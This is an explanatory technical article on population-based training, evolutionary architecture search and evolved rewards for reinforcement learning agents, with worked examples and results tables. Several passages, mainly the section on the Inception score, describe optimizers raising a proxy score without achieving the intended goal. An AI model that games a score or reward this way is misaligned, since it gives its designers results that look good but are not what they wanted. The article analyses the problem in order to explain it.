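# Population-based training, evolutionary architecture search and evolutionary model merging

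## How an evolutionary loop is placed around gradient descent

Population-based training, evolutionary architecture search and evolutionary model merging are machine learning methods that apply selection to whole models, or to instructions for building them. They use two loops. The inner loop trains the weights of one model by gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, either between rounds of selection or before the first round. The slower outer loop scores the candidates, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them, and repeats.

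In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) trace population-based methods to work that Rechenberg and Fogel published separately in 1965, and credit Holland with the operators modeled on genetics a decade later. Researchers began using such methods to tune machine learning systems after that.

### What gradient descent adjusts and what it leaves open

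A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers in the arithmetic that computes its output. Training usually starts from random weights and uses a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. One step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in a game or simulation and collects reward, the same kind of step raises an estimate of the expected reward.

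That rule does not set $\eta$, the number of examples to use per step, or the number of layers in the network. Such settings are hyperparameters. Yu and Zhu (2020), in *Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, define them as parameters that training cannot update, and divide them into those that control training, such as the learning rate, and those that set the network's structure, such as the number of layers. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, instead define hyperparameters as inputs to a learning algorithm and weights as its output. The second definition is safer here because population-based training changes hyperparameters while a model is still learning. The structural hyperparameters together make up the architecture, which specifies the operations the network applies, their order, and which results feed into which.

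Gradient descent does not extend easily to these choices. The number of layers must be a whole number, and a choice between two operations has no gradient. The score may have jumps, flat stretches and many local peaks as the hyperparameters vary, and measuring it at each setting requires a training run. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which takes more than two hours to train on a small dataset on one rented machine.

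One cannot simply minimize the training loss over weights and hyperparameters together. Suppose a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and its loss includes a penalty on large weights, meant to stop the model from memorizing its examples. The penalty is multiplied by a strength between 0.00001 and 100,000. If the same minimization also sets the strength, it will always choose 0.00001, whatever the data, because a smaller penalty always gives a smaller loss. The strength has to be chosen using some measure other than the training loss.

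### Two nested searches

Written out, the problem has one optimization inside another:

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\; Q\big(\theta^{*}(h)\big), \qquad \theta^{*}(h)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta,h)$$

Here $h$ stands for whatever the outer loop controls, $\theta^{*}(h)$ for the weights training produces under $h$, and $Q$ for the score the designers want to raise. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. In *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018) describe ordinary practice in these terms, with the error on the training examples as the inner objective and the error on held-out examples as the outer objective.

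$Q$ and $L$ can differ in more than their data. A designer may care about an image classifier's error rate, but gradient descent lowers a smooth substitute because the error rate itself has no useful gradient. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney describes a wider gap, in which each individual in a population learns to classify accurately but its fitness depends on the cost of its classifications. Since the outer loop uses $Q$ only to compare candidates, $Q$ need not be differentiable. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) make this explicit in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, and their examples include BLEU, a measure of machine translation quality that training usually cannot target directly. They add that the two objectives ought to correlate. If they do not, selection can only choose among differences in $Q$ that arise incidentally from training on $L$.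 Because $Q$ can be any measurable quantity, designers may also choose one that a candidate can raise without doing what they wanted.

For smooth problems, one can instead differentiate the outer score through the training steps, as Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues do, and adjust very many hyperparameters at once. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), search by scores alone suits discrete or nonsmooth choices but does not use the derivative where one exists.

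The exact minimum $\theta^{*}(h)$ is an idealization, because training a neural network stops after a limited number of steps and the loss may have many minima that score differently on $Q$. The outer loop therefore scores a training procedure, defined by its starting weights, step size and number of steps. If training always reached the same minimum, the starting weights would not affect the score and selection could not act on them. Selection can act on them because training is short and there are many minima, so different starting weights can lead to different scores.

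### One turn of the loop

The outer loop copies and alters a candidate's genotype, which may be a list of hyperparameters, an architecture description, a program's text, a set of weights or mixture proportions.

1. Create a population by drawing a number of genotypes at random.
2. Build the model that each genotype describes and train it by gradient descent for a fixed budget.
3. Measure each trained model's score. This number is its fitness.
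4. Select parents, favoring high fitness.
5. Copy the parents' genotypes and mutate the copies, for instance by multiplying a learning rate by 1.2 or swapping one operation for another. Some versions also mix the genotypes of two parents, an operation called crossover.
6. Add the children and remove other candidates, so that the population keeps its size. Most schemes remove the worst; aging evolution removes the oldest.
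7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the best candidate.

The three methods combine evolution with gradient descent differently. In architecture search, a candidate normally finishes training before selection. Population-based training repeatedly interrupts the whole population's training for selection. Model merging starts from models that are already trained, and its outer loop evolves only the recipe for combining them.

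Step 4 has two common forms. In tournament selection, the program draws a small number $S$ of candidates at random, and the best becomes the parent. A larger $S$ makes the search greedier. Truncation selection ranks the population and cuts it at a threshold. In the version used by Jaderberg and colleagues, the program overwrites a model in the bottom 20 percent with a copy of one drawn at random from the top 20 percent. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* that a tournament can start whenever a machine comes free, whereas a scheme with strict generations leaves machines idle until its slowest model finishes.

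CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is a common choice for genotypes made of continuous numbers. In each generation, it samples points from a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), moves the center to a weighted average of the best points, then adapts the distribution's width and orientation so that later samples spread along directions that have worked (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*). Each generation passes on the updated distribution rather than the offspring of individual candidates.

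The evolutionary loop takes a lot of compute because measuring one candidate's fitness can require a whole training run. Bischl and colleagues consider evolution strategies more efficient than random search, but think these methods often still need too many evaluations when each one takes a lot of compute. The outer loop also has its own settings to choose, such as population size and mutation strength.

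### What the score is measured on

Researchers usually split a fixed set of examples into three parts. Gradient descent uses the training data, the evolutionary search measures fitness on the validation data, and the test data are set aside until the search is over. Fitness measured on the training data would favor settings that let a model memorize them. After a search has kept the best of thousands of candidates by their validation scores, the winner's validation score is biased upward, so the test data are needed to give a held-out score, meaning a score on material that played no part in selection. *QuaNAS* (2026), for example, searches using a validation accuracy that takes little compute to measure, then trains the final architecture for longer and evaluates it once on the test data.

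Reinforcement learning often has no dataset to split, so fitness is the average reward over episodes. A held-out score then requires fresh random seeds, or levels and tasks that selection never used.

The low-compute accuracy estimate in *QuaNAS* is a proxy. Training every candidate in full can take thousands of GPU days, by the estimate in *Greedy Network Enlarging* (2021), so most architecture searches score candidates on a proxy task: shorter training, a subset of the data, a smaller dataset, or a shrunken version of the network. The proxy score is usually too low. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), this is harmless as long as the ranking of candidates stays stable. This seems reasonable because tournament and truncation selection use only the order. A proxy can mislead the search if it changes that order, for example by favoring networks that learn quickly in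 the first few passes over the data over networks that end up better.

A high final score alone does not show that evolution helped. The natural comparison is random search, which draws candidates independently from the same space, with no inheritance, and keeps the best. Random search can work well because often only a few hyperparameters matter. Bischl and colleagues illustrate this with two hyperparameters, only one of which has any effect. A regular grid of nine trials tests only three values of that hyperparameter, while nine random trials test nine.

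A tournament with $S=1$ picks its parent at random. Real and colleagues call this a type of random search, but its candidates are still mutated copies of earlier ones. For their baseline, they instead build every model from scratch. A fair comparison between evolution and random search also gives both methods the same number of candidates and the same training, because the best of many draws improves with the number of draws even when nothing is learned. Wu, Li and Yu (2026) note in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* that, in experiments on inheritance, random changes of the same size as the inherited ones can still be an unfair control, because they may fall on parts of the genotype that are never used.

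### What offspring inherit

A child may inherit its parent's hyperparameters, its architecture, the code of its learning program, its initial weights, or its final trained weights. The difference between inheriting initial weights and inheriting trained weights has a history in biology. Lamarck believed that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life, so in Turney's example, a short-necked animal that stretches to reach leaves would have offspring with slightly longer necks. In the alternative that James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896, now named after him, the parent passes on only its ability to stretch, but selection still favors the animals that stretch best.

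*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski et al., 2018) applies the distinction between Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance to neural networks. Under Baldwinian inheritance, a candidate starts from its inherited weights and takes several gradient steps on a task, and its fitness is its performance afterwards. The program then discards the trained weights and gives the offspring a mutated copy of the starting weights and hyperparameters. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the trained weights go back into the genotype. In the Darwinian condition, a network takes no gradient steps and is evaluated with its inherited weights.

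Papers use "Darwinian" in different senses. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) uses it as another name for the Baldwinian arrangement, and Turney calls the Baldwin effect purely Darwinian because acquired traits do not enter the genotype. Fernando and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a condition with no learning at all, which makes it a useful control.

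Population-based training is close to Lamarckian because a copied model keeps its learned weights unchanged and only the hyperparameters mutate. Real and colleagues' search passes on only the architecture and trains each child from scratch, so learning affects which designs survive but is not inherited. Lamarckian inheritance is not always possible, because it requires a way to encode what a candidate has learned in its genotype. For weights, this is a plain copy if parent and child have the same shape. Turney's genotypes encoded a bias for a program that grows decision trees, and he knew of no algorithm that could recover such a bias from a finished tree.

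Four questions apply to every system of this kind. Which score did selection use, on which data, and after how much training? What did the offspring inherit? How well would random search have done in the same space with the same budget? Did the gain hold on data, seeds or tasks that selection had not used? The last question matters more as populations grow, because the top score among thousands of candidates is partly due to luck in measurement.

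## Population-based training

Most ways of tuning hyperparameters waste either compute or time. Random search trains many models at once and keeps only the best. Tuning by hand, or with a statistical model that proposes the next setting, uses the results of earlier runs, but each round has to wait for the last one to finish. Population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg and colleagues developed at DeepMind, begins like a random search, then replaces weaker models with copies of stronger ones during training. With enough machines to train the whole population in parallel, it takes about as long as training one model. It also produces a schedule that varies the hyperparameters during training, whereas random search usually returns one setting for the whole run.

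### The procedure

Each member of the population, or worker, holds its own weights and hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues build the method from five functions:

1. *Step* updates the weights once by gradient descent, using the worker's current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval* measures the worker's fitness. For game-playing agents this is the average reward over the last ten episodes. (Some later versions rank workers on several scores at once.)
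3. *Ready* checks whether the worker has trained long enough since its last change. The game-playing agents waited between one and ten million steps in the game.
4. *Exploit* compares the worker with others. If it is doing badly, it drops its own weights and hyperparameters and takes those of a better worker.
5. *Explore* alters the copied hyperparameters, and training continues from the copied weights.

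Workers coordinate without a central controller. Each writes its score and a saved copy of its weights to shared storage, where the others can read them.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried different rules for *exploit*, including truncation selection and t-test selection. In truncation selection, a worker in the bottom 20 percent copies one in the top 20 percent. In t-test selection, a worker picks another at random and copies it only if the other's last ten rewards are higher on average and Welch's t-test indicates that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For *explore*, they either multiplied each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, or drew a new value from the initial range.

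Multiplying hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2 gives them a slight downward bias. One rise and one fall multiply a setting by 0.96, so a hyperparameter with no effect on fitness typically falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 50 changes. *IMPALA* (2018), which describes a system for training agents across many machines, used 1.2 and 1/1.2 instead. It also allowed no evolution for the first 20 million frames, because very rapid early adaptation reduces diversity, and let a worker copy another only if the other's score was more than five percentage points higher.

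### A worked example

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that has two weights, $a$ and $b$. The goal is to maximize $Q = 1.2 - (a^2 + b^2)$, which peaks at 1.2 when both weights are zero. Gradient descent cannot use $Q$, so it optimizes a substitute, $\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0 a^2 + h_1 b^2)$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. Two workers both start at (0.9, 0.9), where $Q$ is −0.42.

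Worker A has $h = (1, 0)$, so its training shrinks $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Worker B has $h = (0, 1)$ and does the reverse. Trained separately, A ends at (0, 0.9) and B at (0.9, 0), and both stop at $Q = 1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$.

The weaker worker now copies the other's weights every four steps, but each worker keeps its own $h$. The step size is 0.1, so each step shrinks the active weight by 20 percent.

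| After step | Worker A ($a$, $b$) | $Q$ of A | Worker B ($a$, $b$) | $Q$ of B | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.37, 0.90) | 0.25 | (0.90, 0.37) | 0.25 | Tie; B copies A |
| 8 | (0.15, 0.90) | 0.37 | (0.37, 0.37) | 0.93 | A copies B |
| 12 | (0.15, 0.37) | 1.04 | (0.37, 0.15) | 1.04 | Tie |

After twelve steps the pair has reached 1.04 and is still climbing toward 1.2, which neither worker could reach with its own hyperparameters alone. Copying lets one worker build on the other's progress. In the full method, the copying worker also alters its $h$ slightly, but Jaderberg and colleagues found that this improved only a little on copying alone.

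The example is kind to the method, because progress on $a$ never undoes progress on $b$.

### Results against random search

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the baseline was random search with the same number of workers and training steps. The image generators had a stronger baseline, a population of the same size using the best learning-rate schedule the researchers could find among several standard ones.

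| Task | Workers | Baseline | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels (% of human score) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games (% of human score) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 small tasks (% of human score) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation, BLEU on the selection set | 32 | 23.71 | 24.23 |
| The same, BLEU on the test set | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, Inception score used for selection | 45 | 6.38 | 6.80 |
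| The same, Inception score used for reporting | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gains were uneven. In DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, the best agent on one maze level went from 114 to 149 percent of the human score. That level requires the agent to remember where a goal is, and PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of experience over which the network's memory was trained. Three of the fifteen levels showed no gain. In StarCraft II, the score rose from 95 to 125 points on a task in which the agent's soldiers fight two kinds of enemy unit, but stayed at about 3,345 on another task. This design of agent already did especially well on the four Atari games, so the 34-point gain may not carry over to Atari games in general.

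In the translation experiment, random search achieved about three quarters of PBT's improvement over the original hyperparameters. Others had tuned those hyperparameters heavily, by hand and by Bayesian optimization, but for training on eight processors. Jaderberg and colleagues used one processor and a sixteenth as much text per step. In this setup, the original hyperparameters scored 21.23 on the test set. Random search over the learning rate and three dropout rates (dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training) raised the score to 22.30, and PBT reached 22.65. PBT's lead over random search was 0.35 on the test set and 0.52 on the set used for selection, as one would expect if selecting on that set raised PBT's lead there.

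### Which parts produce the gain

PBT copies weights and tunes hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues tested each part without the other on four DeepMind Lab levels, using 20 workers.

| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory matching task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe, by color | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
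| Random maze with goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

They conclude that copying weights helps somewhat by itself and that combining it with evolving hyperparameters works best. The second conclusion looks right on average, but the first is less well supported, since copying weights alone beat random search on two levels and lost on the other two. Evolving hyperparameters without copying weights did worst, probably because hyperparameters that suit a strong worker at that moment may not suit the weaker worker that receives them.

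Another ablation used PBT's final hyperparameters, unchanged, from the start of training. This did less well than full PBT, so a large part of the benefit came from changing the hyperparameters over time.

Population size strongly affected PBT's performance. On Ms. Pac-Man, increasing the number of workers from ten to eighty raised PBT's score from 5,509 to 9,001, while random search's rose only from 5,635 to 6,506. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend at least 20 workers, which is an obstacle when a single training run already fills the available machines.

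*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) compared eight PBT workers with eight independent runs at equal compute, using reinforcement learning on logic puzzles to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. Starting from hand-tuned settings, the models averaged 77.6 percent test accuracy with PBT and 75.4 percent without. The average overstates PBT's advantage because the method replaces its weakest workers with copies of better ones. Someone who trains eight models usually keeps one, and the model with the best validation score reached 78.1 percent with PBT and 78.0 percent without.

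The best model reached 76.7 percent with PBT and 45.9 percent without it when training started from deliberately poor settings, such as too high a learning rate. The runs without PBT had improved before they collapsed, and the scores come from the last fifth of training, so keeping an earlier checkpoint would have narrowed this gap. Copying without changing hyperparameters prevented the collapse, but the score stopped at about 70 percent. PBT mostly protected against a bad configuration here, and added almost nothing to the best model when the configuration was already good.

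### Selection one interval ahead

PBT compares workers at the end of each interval, so it favors whatever raises fitness soonest. Let $F_t$ be a worker's fitness after interval $t$. Its total gain over $T$ intervals is

$$F_T - F_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (F_t - F_{t-1}).$$

Choosing the largest gain at every round maximizes the total gain only if early choices don't affect later gains. In neural network training they usually do. Suppose that cutting the learning rate now gains 15 points over the next interval and 5 over the one after, while waiting gains 10 and then 20. At the first comparison, the worker that cut early leads by 15 to 10, so the worker that waited may be overwritten with a copy of it, even though waiting would have gained 30 points in total and cutting early only 20.

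PBT's preference for short-term gains does the most harm when it tunes the learning rate. Large steps make the weights keep overshooting the low points of the loss, and smaller steps let them settle, so accuracy jumps as soon as the rate is cut. The cut also stops most of the movement toward better regions, so good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of training. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) used PBT to tune the learning rate for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million labeled photographs, and PBT cut the rate early. They then trained new networks on the winning workers' schedules to remove the effect of any luck in the inherited weights. These networks averaged 71.7 percent test accuracy, against 76.6 percent for a standard hand-tuned schedule.

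The same thing happens in reinforcement learning if training lasts long enough. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained simulated robots with 32 workers and a selection round every million steps. After 50 million steps, PBT roughly matched or beat random search in four of five tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind in four of five. On the Walker2D task, PBT scored 3,822 to random search's 3,309 after 50 million steps, but 3,870 to 7,005 after a billion.

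Chebykin (2026), in *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning*, attributes the problem to the length of the interval between selection rounds. For a fixed amount of training, more rounds mean shorter intervals, so selection is based on the effects of hyperparameters over fewer gradient steps. The papers that introduced PBT and its main successors used 20 to 200 rounds, and none discussed the choice.

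Several variants of PBT replace the random changes in the *explore* step with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past gains and proposes the settings with the largest predicted gain in the next interval. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) shows that these variants approach the greedy schedule. An earlier published proof that they approach the best possible schedule wrongly treated the sum above as if it could be maximized term by term. The paper tests this on an altered version of the two-weight problem, in which lowering a hyperparameter quickly helps at first but builds up a penalty. The Bayesian variants took an early lead and then stalled. Ordinary PBT finished ahead of them because its random changes could not lower the hyperparameter as fast.

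### One surviving ancestor

Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees of their populations. In both the Atari and image-generation runs, all the final workers descended from a single initial worker.

This is weak evidence of that ancestor's quality. Copying can eliminate a founding line but never restore one, so the number of lines can only fall, and one line would eventually take over even if the scores were pure noise. Selection changes how quickly this happens and, one hopes, which line wins. Several lines survived for a long time in these runs, so the search was not committed to one from the beginning.

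A worker may score well because of a few lucky episodes, and copying it then gains nothing. Or it may have stumbled on a useful behavior that others missed, which its copies keep because PBT passes on trained weights, a Lamarckian form of inheritance. Jaderberg and colleagues count this spread of lucky exploration among the method's advantages. Doulazmi and colleagues tested it by fixing all hyperparameters at their defaults, so that PBT could only copy weights. On two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying beat 32 independent runs. On the same tasks, PBT did worse when it also tuned hyperparameters than when it only copied weights.

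On other tasks, copying did worse than the independent runs even with hyperparameters fixed. The population had filled with near-identical workers stuck at the same mediocre solution. In the Humanoid task, for example, a simulated body may settle into running on one leg, and any change from that gait lowers the reward at first. Doulazmi and colleagues call this diversity collapse, and distinguish it from the premature cut in learning rates, which they call hyperparameter collapse.

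Xu and colleagues copy weights less often, to avoid copying a worker that scored well by chance. Their validation set has only 229 puzzles, so two equally good workers can easily differ by a few points. Only workers in the bottom quarter change. Among these, a worker that trails the leader by a moderate margin keeps its weights and alters its hyperparameters, and one that trails by more copies the leader's weights. Xu and colleagues also compare workers at equal compute, since a worker could otherwise look better just because it had trained longer.

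### Remedies and their measured gains

Dalibard and Jaderberg changed the fitness measure in their method, FIRE PBT, which splits the population into groups. One group selects on current accuracy, as in ordinary PBT. For a member of the next group, a separate worker copies its weights, trains them with the first group's hyperparameters, and records how fast accuracy climbs. This rate determines the member's fitness. A network with a high learning rate and mediocre accuracy can therefore survive if its weights improve quickly once the learning rate falls. If the worker does significantly better than the first group's best member, that member copies the worker's weights.

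On ImageNet this raised the accuracy of the resulting schedules from 71.7 to 76.5 percent, about the same as the 76.6 percent reached by the existing hand-tuned schedule. It used 50 workers, though a version with 22 reached 76.0 percent. Dalibard and Jaderberg state that the method assumes that if two networks have similar accuracy and similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

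Doulazmi and colleagues regard that as a strong assumption and prefer to wait and see. They divide 32 workers into four groups that select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Groups exchange members under an asymmetric rule. When a slow-selecting group has the better worker, a fast-selecting group takes its weights and hyperparameters. In the other direction only the weights pass, so a learning rate that has fallen too early cannot spread to the slow groups. Scores after a billion steps, taken over seven random seeds, were:

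| Task | Random search | PBT | Multiple-frequencies PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Ordinary PBT with longer intervals achieves part of this gain more simply. It also beat random search in most cases, but the best interval differed by task (50 million steps for Humanoid, 25 million for HalfCheetah), and nobody knows it in advance. Running four intervals at once avoids having to choose one, but requires a population large enough to divide among them.

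*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026) presents a method for populations of eight. It starts with short intervals, each 1 percent of the training budget. When progress stalls, the method restarts with intervals twice as long. Half the workers get new random weights, and the rest shrink their existing weights and add noise. This preserves some of what those workers learned while letting them move away from weights that have stopped improving. On eight image-classification and robot-control tasks, the method clearly outperformed random search and five earlier PBT variants with untuned intervals. When the researchers tried four intervals for each earlier variant and kept the best one for each task, the Bayesian variant BG-PBT scored higher than the new method, but not significantly. That comparison favored the older methods,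 which used four times the compute and had their intervals chosen after the results were known.

None of these methods is best everywhere. In the 2025 comparison by Chebykin and colleagues, with 22 workers, FIRE PBT finished first on two image-classification tasks, where cutting the learning rate early does lasting damage. The Bayesian variants, despite being greedy, finished first on two robot-control tasks with frequent selection. In the restart experiments, which used only eight workers, FIRE PBT came last among the untuned variants, probably because its groups were too small.

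### The Inception score as a fitness measure

In the earlier experiments, the fitness measure reasonably captured what the designers wanted. This was less true of the image-generation experiment, which trained generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Neither network's loss is a reliable measure of image quality, so Jaderberg and colleagues used the Inception score as the fitness measure.

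To compute it, one shows the generated images to an image classifier. For each image $x$ the classifier gives probabilities $p(y|x)$ over its classes, and $p(y)$ is the average of these over all images. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big) = \exp\big(H(y) - H(y|x)\big),$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is high when the classifier is sure about each image and the images cover many classes. It runs from 1 to the number of classes.

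A generator can raise its Inception Score without making realistic images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) gives an example in which the "images" are single numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves centered at −1 and 1. Real data near zero could have come from either curve, which lowers the score. A generator that outputs only extreme values, half hugely negative and half hugely positive, gets the maximum score of 2, although none of its outputs resemble the data. Numbers drawn uniformly between −100 and 100 also score higher than the real data. The formula also implies that a generator that kept repeating one convincing image per class would get a perfect score.

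The score also depends on the classifier used to compute it. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with two versions of the Inception network that were almost equally accurate. The scores were 9.74 and 10.85, a difference more than twice PBT's gain of 0.44. PBT and its baseline were presumably scored with the same classifier, so this does not explain the gain, but it makes comparisons with scores from other papers unreliable. The usual version of the score also suits CIFAR-10 poorly, because its classifier was trained on ImageNet's thousand classes and sorts many CIFAR-10 pictures into classes such as "moving van" and "milk can".

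Jaderberg and colleagues saw part of this danger. Selecting on the standard score from the ImageNet classifier might have overfitted the models to the measure they meant to report, so they selected on a score from a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which was also much faster to run. PBT's advantage was 0.42 on the selection score and 0.44 on the reported one, so it did not come from quirks of the small classifier. The highest standard score any generator reached during training was 7.02, compared with 6.89 for the generator they chose, so selecting on the standard score would have raised the reported result by 0.13.

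The two scores use different classifiers but the same formula, so they share its faults. A generator that repeats one good image per class would do well on both. Jaderberg and colleagues print sample images from both generators but report no human ratings, so the evidence that the pictures improved is fairly weak. Gross exploitation of the score still seems unlikely here. The generator's 6.89 is well below what real CIFAR-10 photographs score, and the search controlled only two learning rates, so it could choose only among generators that ordinary adversarial training produces. The risk is much greater when the outer loop can also rewrite the reward that the inner loop learns from, as some later versions of PBT allow.

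## Evolving the reward an agent learns from

In the experiments described so far, the designers fixed what the inner loop learned to do, and the outer loop adjusted how it learned. An outer loop can also set the inner loop's objective, which in reinforcement learning means evolving the reward. Each agent learns from its own reward, and selection keeps the agents that do best on the designers' goal. Researchers try this because that goal is often a poor reward to learn from.

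### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take a learning agent, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards it could learn from, and a distribution $P$ of environments in which it should do well. A fitness function $F$ scores the agent's whole life by the designers' goal. The optimal reward is

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P}\big[F(H_{r,M})\big]$$

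where $H_{r,M}$ is the history of the agent's life when it learns from reward $r$ in environment $M$. This is a bilevel problem, with the reward in the place that hyperparameters usually take.

If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the reward given directly for the goal, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well on average, and it can do far better. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird hunting worms on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. Once the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

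| What the bird learns from | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only (the goal) | 1.09 |
| No reward, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The bird whose reward was the goal itself did much worse than one that moved at random. It plans with a model based only on the current view, so the model predicts worms wherever the bird has eaten before, and the bird gets stuck. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not recently taken from the same square. The second term keeps the bird searching the corridors for its whole life.

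Designers often add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. Such rewards would not have been enough here, because the bird had to change its behavior lastingly to make up for its faulty model.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether such limitations explain the gain. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it moved at random under any reward. With eight steps or more, it could always plan a route to the worm, so no other reward could do better than rewarding the goal itself. A separate reward helped only at planning depths in between. They conjecture that the benefit disappears for any agent without limits. If so, an evolved reward is partly fitted to the weaknesses of the learner it evolved with and may not suit a different one.

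The balance between the parts of a reward can be delicate. In another simulation, by Singh, Lewis and Barto, fitness counted only the time an agent spent not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Out of 3,240 rewards, every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalized thirst. A thirst penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but it then ate too little.

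The definition does not require evolution. These early studies mostly searched a grid of possible rewards or sampled them adaptively, and Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward by gradient steps during the agent's life. Other work uses evolution more literally. In the simulation described in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit a reward function from a parent, and births and deaths depend on each agent's age and energy rather than on a central score.

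### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) evolved rewards on a much larger scale in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The maps vary from game to game.

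An agent sees only the pixels on its screen and makes 4,500 decisions per game. Winning gives it one signal at the end, which provides very little information about which decisions helped. Agents trained on this signal alone learned nothing.

The game also registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. Each agent's genotype includes a table that assigns a reward to each kind of event. The researchers used Quake's default points for these events as a baseline.

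| Event | Starting sign in the agent's table | Quake's default points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent picks up a flag, returns a flag, or tags an opponent without one (3 events) | + | 1 each |
| Teammate picks up or returns a flag (2 events) | + | 0 |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (3 events) | − | 0 |
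| Opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (2 events) | − | 0 |

The researchers chose which events were rewarded and which were penalized, and drew the starting sizes of these rewards and penalties at random between 0.1 and 10. A mutation raised or lowered a size by 20 percent, so evolution could change how much each event mattered but not whether it was rewarded or penalized.

For agent $p$, with reward table $\mathbf{w}_p$, the two loops maximize

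$$J_{\text{inner}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_t)\Big],\qquad J_{\text{outer}}=\Pr(\text{the team of agent } p \text{ wins})$$

where $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$ and $\gamma=0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. Reinforcement learning raises the first quantity by changing the network's weights. Population-based training raises the second by changing the reward tables and hyperparameters.

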